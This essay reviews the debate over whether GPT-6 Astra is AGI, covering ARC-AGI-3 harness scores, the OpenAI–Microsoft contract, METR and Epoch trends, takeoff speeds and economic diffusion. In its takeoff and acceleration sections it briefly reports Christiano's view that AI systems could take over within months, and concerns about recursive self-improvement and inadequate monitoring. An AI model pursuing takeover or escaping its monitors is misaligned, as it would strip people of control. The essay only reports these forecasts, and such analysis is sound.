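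Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought the claim couldn't be assessed because AGI has no stable definition to measure it against.

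*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a research association, compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's game, the Lovelace test (can a machine create something that its designers can't explain?) and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For Turing's game and the Lovelace test, the paper could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It found that Astra did well in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games, but had not been directly evaluated on several other proposed dimensions. It also found no test that the field accepts as decisive.

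Markets gave no clear sign that investors believed AGI had arrived, either. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates are a better guide than share prices. As a rule of thumb, he expects real rates to rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth, but they barely moved in response to Astra. Bond prices reflect expected growth, however, so an investor who believed that AGI existed but would spread slowly would have had no reason to trade bonds.

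### One model, two scores

The most disputed evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, then finish each level. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. It scores AI systems on efficiency by comparing the number of actions they take on each level with the median for the people who finished it.

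On launch day ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of scores for the same model:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model keeps between moves. With the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes and loses the private reasoning behind them after every move. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses the record of the game when it grows long. With the Provider Adapter, Astra did nearly as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum, so forgetting probably explains most of its trouble with the standard harness.

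OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and condensing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that its products use both settings, so a test without them misrepresents what customers get. It also estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%, even though people can solve every game in the benchmark.

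ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that its official scores use one standard harness so that it can compare companies fairly. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to win with that harness by deciding for itself what is worth writing down. Both sides have a point, because the two harnesses measure different things. The adapter's 99.9% is the better guide to how Astra will perform with its maker's own software. The standard harness is better for measuring progress between models, and scores on it rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses.

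The higher score is also less special than it looks. Strands Agents, which makes such software, says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. If the vendor's claim about its own product holds up, a model already on sale in July could match Astra's best score. Opus 5's release hadn't set off a comparable round of AGI declarations.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can, with no more experience than they need. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of that ability. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a person starting a new job often has to work out what the goal should be. The benchmark can reveal a gap between AI and people, but passing it closes only that gap. ARC Prize had said this when it launched the benchmark, so it didn't invent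 the reservation to exclude Astra. However, it had wrongly predicted that AI would continue to need more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company, and that their agreement would restrict Microsoft's access to future technology if the board of OpenAI's nonprofit declared AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to object. The contract reportedly also contained the $100 billion profit threshold.

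According to a *Wired* report cited by *Fortune*, the clause also led people inside OpenAI to argue about whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, because publishing it might complicate a later declaration of AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel verified one, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. The announcement didn't say what test the experts would apply. The companies dropped the idea in an amendment of April 27, 2026, which continues the payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as quoted by the newsletter Tech Trenches. At the Astra launch, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept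 or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

With billions of dollars at stake, Microsoft and OpenAI tried relying on a board's judgement, reportedly a profit figure, and a panel, and then took AGI out of the payment terms. They evidently didn't trust that both sides would know when AGI had been built. But this doesn't prove that AGI can't be recognised. Microsoft had been pushing to remove the clause because it stood to lose by it, and would have wanted it removed even if AGI had been easy to detect.

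### Why people disagree

Money explains some of the disagreement. The Next Web points out that Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 and sells the chips that Astra was trained on. Huang's post promised another 400,000 chips. OpenAI's behaviour fits its incentives less neatly. Declaring AGI could have freed it from payments to Microsoft, but it never did so. Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the payments stopped depending on a declaration. Perhaps the word became easier to use once it had no legal consequences. Tech Trenches emphasises the dates but concedes that they don't establish a motive. Money also can't explain the views of Cowen or those in the *Nature* comment, since neither came from a chip seller.

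People also change their standards. Forrester accuses sceptics of this, and Marcus is its main example. He helped to develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but when he answered Huang he used a harder list of ten tasks that he had written with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Completing eight would count as strong evidence of generality. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few adults could do. Forrester is right that this is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. However, Marcus and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, before the other definition came out, so Marcus chose the stricter of two existing standards rather than inventing one for Astra.

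People sometimes have good reason to raise the bar for AGI. In 1950 it was reasonable to think that a machine able to pass for human in conversation could also do most of what humans do. GPT-4.5 passed that test but couldn't do most of what humans do, so people learned that the test was a worse guide than it had seemed. Raising the bar is suspicious when someone never says in advance what would change their mind.

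Standards for AGI can also drop. OpenAI's charter still defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company has its own test of such work, GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of the Astra launch. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version and found that Astra ranked well below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. One benchmark can't show how Astra would do in whole jobs held for months, but a company applying its own charter would have started with this evidence rather than the personal feeling Brockman offered.

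The explanation that fits the most cases is that people judge AI by different abilities, which is easy to do because AI is much better at some tasks than others. In November 2026, for example, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that there was still no car that could drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot came close to an eight-year-old. NDTV quotes readers who objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

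LeCun didn't dispute the proof when he replied to Musk, whose claim didn't depend on robots. A system that could do the mathematics, drive a car and do the eight-year-old's chores would end this argument, but by then many people would say AGI had arrived years earlier.

### Obvious to whom?

People who work at an AI company can use a new model months before the public, so its importance could be obvious to them while people outside don't know about it. OpenAI's Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, about half a year before its public release the following March. He says staff could tell from their first conversation with it that it would change the world.

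Early access to GPT-4 didn't make the staff good at predicting what would happen next. Before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. Brockman recalls that the company had to pay about 200 people to test it. He says that after seeing GPT-4, he couldn't imagine anyone wanting the older model, but the public loved ChatGPT.

The AGI Society notes that in September 2026, while outsiders argued over Astra, OpenAI already had a more capable internal model, which it credited with a proposed proof of a famous mathematical problem. Live Science reports that the company later abandoned the planned rollout of another successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The first system that nearly everyone would accept as AGI might therefore be one the public can't use, and outsiders would have to rely on its maker's claims about it.

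Brockman, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, could all use Astra before its release, but they still didn't agree that it was AGI. Brockman thought that AGI had probably arrived, while Altman thought the term irrelevant. On the day of Huang's post, Pachocki published an essay calling for extreme caution because no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His argument didn't depend on whether Astra was AGI.

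## Do smooth gains in ability add up to a sudden change?

People who can't agree on whether a system is AGI might still agree that something changed abruptly when it appeared. New AI systems might be able to do things that slightly earlier ones couldn't do at all. Or their abilities might improve steadily while their usefulness jumps, because in many jobs a system is useless until it reaches a certain level of performance.

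### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a critical scale, and then did much better. "Scale" mainly meant the computation used in training, the number of adjustable values in the model, and the amount of training data. Nobody could have predicted these jumps by extending the curve from smaller models. According to *Emergence* (2025), the 2022 paper gave a rigorous form to a feeling many people had when ChatGPT came out, that the field had gone through something like a phase transition.

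Wei and colleagues didn't claim that every ability behaves this way. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they also found many that improve smoothly, some that get worse with scale, and others that no model had yet shown.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from the scoring. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has five digits, and the test gives a point only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The model's accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the curve becomes smooth and predictable when researchers switch to a measure that gives partial credit, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct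 piece of the answer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule. Let *Z* be a continuous score for how well a model does on a task, and let τ be the bar for a pass. A pass/fail test reports only

*A* = the probability that *Z* is greater than τ.

If *Z* varies little between attempts, a small rise in its typical value can put nearly all of them over the bar, raising *A* from almost 0 to almost 1.

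Later work found that scoring explains some of the jumps but not all. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 language models through training. After training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (pieces of words), every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next. The benefit from earlier text, a continuous measure, rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information). At the same time, the models formed "induction heads", small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

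*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that within a single training run, sharp transitions do occur in continuous measures and in models' internal workings. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

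So ability can jump, but these studies give little support to the idea of a sudden AGI. Each jump is in a particular skill, and many happen partway through training, when only the developers could see them. Users notice a jump only if it happens between one released model and the next.

Schaeffer's argument is also limited outside the laboratory because customers often use all-or-nothing scores, though these may be a poor way to study how models learn. For example, a customer would count a five-digit payment as wrong if one digit were wrong.

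### How small errors add up

Long tasks are all-or-nothing in the same way. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p* to the power *n*:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

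When a system's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, progress seems to be slowing near the top of the scale. Yet the same gains take the system from hopeless to unreliable to good at a 100-step task, without any special change inside it.

The same formula gives the length of task that a system completes half the time, which is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles the length, so if developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the length grows exponentially without any jump in ability.

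The formula assumes that the system never repairs its mistakes. If a system errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. A mediocre system could therefore become useful quite quickly by learning to check its own work.

Human checking can produce another jump. Suppose a bookkeeper takes an hour to prepare a report and half an hour to check one prepared by an AI system. If the system's report is wrong, she has to prepare it herself from scratch. A system that is right half the time saves her nothing on average. Better accuracy can save her up to half an hour as long as she checks every report. Once the system is reliable enough that she decides to trust it and stops checking, it saves her almost the whole hour. The last small improvement in accuracy then saves about as much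 time as all the earlier ones together.

Real work doesn't follow the formula exactly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks on their own. Their success rate rose quickly between March and October 2026, but not all at once. It went from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

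The averages also combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If errors were random and equally likely at every step, a system that succeeded 46% of the time on three-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the real figure at OpenAI at about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. One likely reason is that agents do some kinds of work well at almost any length and fail at others even when the task is short.

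This clustering spreads the change out. A company has thousands of different tasks, and if they become automatable at different times, the company changes gradually. A sudden change is therefore quite likely in one task but much less likely in the whole economy.

### Epoch's index

A break in the overall trend should show up in measures that cover many abilities or many years. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch fits a statistical model to the scores to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so it can compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

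GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, and Epoch puts the general pace since 2024 at 14 to 15. Astra is therefore where the existing trend would have put it, although Brockman thought that AGI had probably arrived with it. It scored two points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out the same week, but is behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167.

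Epoch did find one break in the index, in April 2024, after which the best score rose nearly twice as fast as before. The break came a year after some researchers called GPT-4 an early AGI and a year before Tyler Cowen said the same of o3, so it doesn't match any well-known declaration of AGI.

A single average could rise smoothly even if one important ability improved suddenly, and it covers only what the benchmarks test.

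### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then give the same tasks to an AI model and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original study combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were 66 fragments of programming work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest were research problems that give an expert eight hours to make progress.

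*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that horizons grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In a revision with more tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a later correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Other recent estimates are around four months. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

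Epoch's index and METR's time horizon agree more closely than the shapes of their curves suggest. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months. Steady progress on the index would therefore mean exponential growth in the time horizon, which would become eight times longer in a year.

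In 2026 the test became too easy to measure the best models well. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the suite contained too few tasks that these models failed. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it published three measurements for GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust.

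The result was hard to interpret. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative, even though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be real or might be a statistical artefact.

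METR published a longer and more open-ended set of tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report from MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

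Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole line without changing its slope. However, METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, and that bias could still change the slope.

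The trend in METR's tasks is thus fairly solid, but what it means for ordinary work is uncertain. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample was small and biased. He also calls the tasks unrealistic because a computer can score them, they involve no other people, and mistakes are rarely penalized. Naam's calculations support him, putting benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon at 33 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the figure at Google.

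### A change of pace inside Anthropic

The best evidence for a recent acceleration comes from models the public can't use. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for three models more capable than any on sale. The company's own capability scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI systems improving their successors with little human help). METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

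The public models alone give less clear evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that their progress could be a single step up at Claude Mythos, released to a few organisations in the spring of 2026, with no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Naam replies that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

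If the break is real, it is a change in the rate of progress, not a sudden jump in ability. It came about two months before the AGI claims of December 2025 and almost a year before OpenAI announced "the AGI era". Nobody noted it at the time, and METR needed privileged access to find it a year later.

### Gradual and abrupt takeoff

The argument over sudden change is much older than these measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a self-improving AI could go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or hours. Part of his case was that evolution suggests a modest change in a mind might make an enormous difference to what it can achieve. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans have visited the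 Moon.

In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against expecting a sudden change. Natural selection didn't favor animals for building rockets, so that ability could appear late and suddenly, as a by-product of other changes. AI developers, however, are trying to make useful systems at every stage, so before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one and made a lot of money from it.

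Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", by which he meant that the world economy would double in some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, which would be the fastest in history. At the current rate of roughly 3%, a doubling takes more than 20 years.

By November 2026 his forecast was much more alarming. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. A person can believe that AI improves without jumps and still expect almost no time to react. But the new forecast fits awkwardly with his old definition of a fast takeoff. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, so if explosive growth began in 2027, it would count as fast under that definition.

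In a study completed in 2020, the research group AI Impacts searched nearly 40 technological trends for sudden jumps. It found ten clear cases in which more than a century's worth of progress, at the previous rate, came at once. The researchers had sought out trends in which people suspected a jump, so the proportion among all technologies is probably lower. Large jumps are rare, but not rare enough to rule one out for AI.

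The atomic bomb, the standard example of a sudden breakthrough, was among the ten. It brought thousands of years' worth of progress at once in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were so expensive.

### Three ways a threshold could matter

One missing piece could be holding back many abilities, and adding it would improve them all at once. Lasting memory is the most plausible candidate. Such a jump would look the most like the popular idea of AGI, and it should appear as a step in Epoch's index if the benchmarks test what has changed. So far the index has shown changes of slope but no step.

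Smooth gains in reliability can carry a system past the point where people stop checking its work, and this will happen at different times for different jobs. As a rough illustration, if the error rate per step halves every four months, the length of task the system can do grows tenfold in about 13 months, so tasks of 100 and 1,000 steps would become feasible about a year apart. That pace would seem gradual to a laboratory that tests its models every week but very fast to members of a profession that requires five years of training.

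Crossing the bar could also change who is in charge of the work. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that an AI system's speed and stamina help little while people coordinate the work, because everyone has to wait for them. Once AI systems do most of the coordinating, a manager might return each morning to find two weeks' worth of work done overnight. People could go fairly quickly from using a tool to watching it work, even if nobody can point to the insight that made AGI possible.

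AI could contribute a little more to AI research each month until each round of improvement speeds up the next enough to make the process self-sustaining, much as a growing lump of plutonium can sustain a chain reaction once it reaches critical mass. Models just before and just after that point could have almost the same test scores.

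## How quickly do new AI abilities spread through the economy?

A new AI ability changes nothing in a hospital or a law firm until someone there uses it. Because of this delay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

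Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and they still expect its effects to arrive gradually. Fast progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't refute their forecast. A critic would have to show that better AI also spreads faster.

### From a method to reorganised work

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) expands Narayanan and Kapoor's three stages of invention, innovation and diffusion to four by splitting diffusion in two. People first learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. Narayanan has matched each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for invention, studies of people working with and without a tool for innovation, surveys for early adoption, and economic statistics for the changes in organisations and laws. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence only about invention.

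AI systems improve slowly at skills they can learn only in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars, by contrast, took about 20 years to develop because engineers had to test them in traffic, as Second Thoughts points out in *Lab vs. Life*. Office work can be more like driving than chess, because much of what employees know about how their firm works isn't written down.

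A product built with a good method may still work poorly. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Even when a product is good, people need time to discover what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. ChatGPT's design was partly responsible. Altman said that the share among free users rose from under 1% to 7% within days after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically in August 2025.

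The last stage is the hardest to speed up because many people have to change together. For example, no airline or controller can replace the air traffic control system alone, and it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from not modernising it is obvious.

Slow adoption can also delay the next invention, if developers need experience from real use to improve their methods. This feedback is how Narayanan and Kapoor get from ordinary delays to a forecast of decades. The forecast depends on their claim that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement", and most of the disagreement is about that claim.

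### Forty years of electric motors

Electricity is the standard example of slow diffusion. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric lighting. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might well have seen dynamos everywhere but no sign of them in the productivity statistics. Motors took roughly another two decades to reach half of factory power.

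Factory buildings explain much of the delay between the arrival of electric motors and the rise in productivity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove machines on several floors through belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the belts and the building and gained little. Giving each machine its own motor brought larger gains, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War and attributes it to this new kind of factory.

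Some of this delay doesn't apply to AI, because people can use a chatbot on the computers and internet connections they already have, without rebuilding their offices. The delay from reorganising work may well carry over. Like the factory owner who kept the belts, an insurer might use AI to draft letters but still send every letter through five approvals.

The history also shows that an economy can gain little from a slowly spreading technology for a long time and then change considerably within a decade. Productivity rose unevenly over the forty years, speeding up once enough factories had reorganised.

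### Many users, few hours

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about AI, but it has asked two different questions. The older question was whether the firm had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. About 4% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% two years later. The newer question covers any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, so more firms say yes, and combining the two sets of answers would show a false jump in AI use. On the newer question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

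Neither question measures how much a firm uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure how intensively AI is used, and cite a survey from August 2024 which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points.

Those figures are more than two years old, and they don't look especially slow compared with the spread of electricity. The share of work hours is roughly comparable to David's share of factory power. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of that power eighteen years after the first generating stations, and generative AI may have reached nearly the same share of work hours within two years of ChatGPT's release. The survey also asked people about their own use, so it would have missed AI that runs inside a company's software without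 anyone prompting it.

Personal computers are a closer comparison. The same survey found that generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs reached 20% within three years of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and that PC owners may have used their machines for many more hours. They think AI may have spread more slowly than the PC if adoption is measured by hours of use.

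ChatGPT's growth is the most famous evidence that AI spreads quickly. A widely shared chart shows it reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that social networks are of little use until friends join, that Netflix required a subscription, and that a count after two months only measures how many people were curious enough to try it. They add that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. But growth continued, and in October 2025 Altman announced 800 million weekly users, a company figure that includes people who sent a single message that week.

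Revenue is stronger evidence that AI is being used, because customers don't usually keep paying for something they never use. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, Sherwood News reported. In September 2026 Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. These are run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company they exceed what it earned in the past twelve months. Even allowing for large errors in the press figures, businesses are buying AI much faster than factories bought motors.

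### More code, not many more releases

The benefits of companies' spending on AI are less clear than the costs. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey from August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed flat at 37%. A firm that started using agents in the spring may not have results yet. Real gains can also fail to raise profits, because when every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition tends to pass the savings on to customers.

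Software provides better evidence, since developers leave a record of nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output. Their pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) rose to 2.09 times the baseline.

Pressure from management seems to explain little of this increase. Management's order itself accounted for a rise of only about 9%. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, when it would probably have shrunk if developers had been splitting their changes into smaller pieces. Each developer's gain began when they started using AI and reached a doubling after about nine months with the tool. Some of the gain came from longer hours, as developers were active on about one more day a month and off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11%.

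Nine months is much shorter than a delay of decades. But a colleague still has to review a pull request, which is only a step towards something a customer can use. He and his colleagues also found that bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6 and new features by a factor of 2.1. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A 30% gain would still be very large if the releases were as valuable as before, because productivity in rich countries usually takes more than a decade to grow that much. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is a reason to doubt that the releases were as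 valuable.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

If AI could already replace employees on a large scale, some of the effect should be visible in layoffs. In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor looked for this effect in software and found that companies often blamed AI for cuts that had other causes. The payments company Block, for example, cited new ways of working with AI when it announced 4,000 layoffs, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they had put in place.

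Official filings point the same way. New York State requires companies to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it added a box to tick if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers in the filings. But companies fill in the form themselves and may have reasons not to tick the box.

Layoffs are probably a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that firms tend to respond to AI by hiring more slowly, because firing people is expensive and loses knowledge the firm needs. Federal Reserve economists estimate that the number of US software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. Their method leaves out the self-employed, so part of the apparent slowdown may come from engineers who started businesses.

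A Stanford study known as "Canaries in the Coal Mine" found a larger effect among young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to compare workers in jobs where AI can do more of the work with workers in jobs where it can do less. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The first version, a year earlier, put the decline at 13%. The update found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

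Remote work might explain part of the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, so they also moved home during the pandemic. A manager who never sits next to a beginner may prefer to hire someone who needs less teaching. Interest rates might also have contributed, because they rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies cut back their hiring. The gap has kept growing since then, which fits AI better than a single rise in interest rates, but doesn't rule out remote work.

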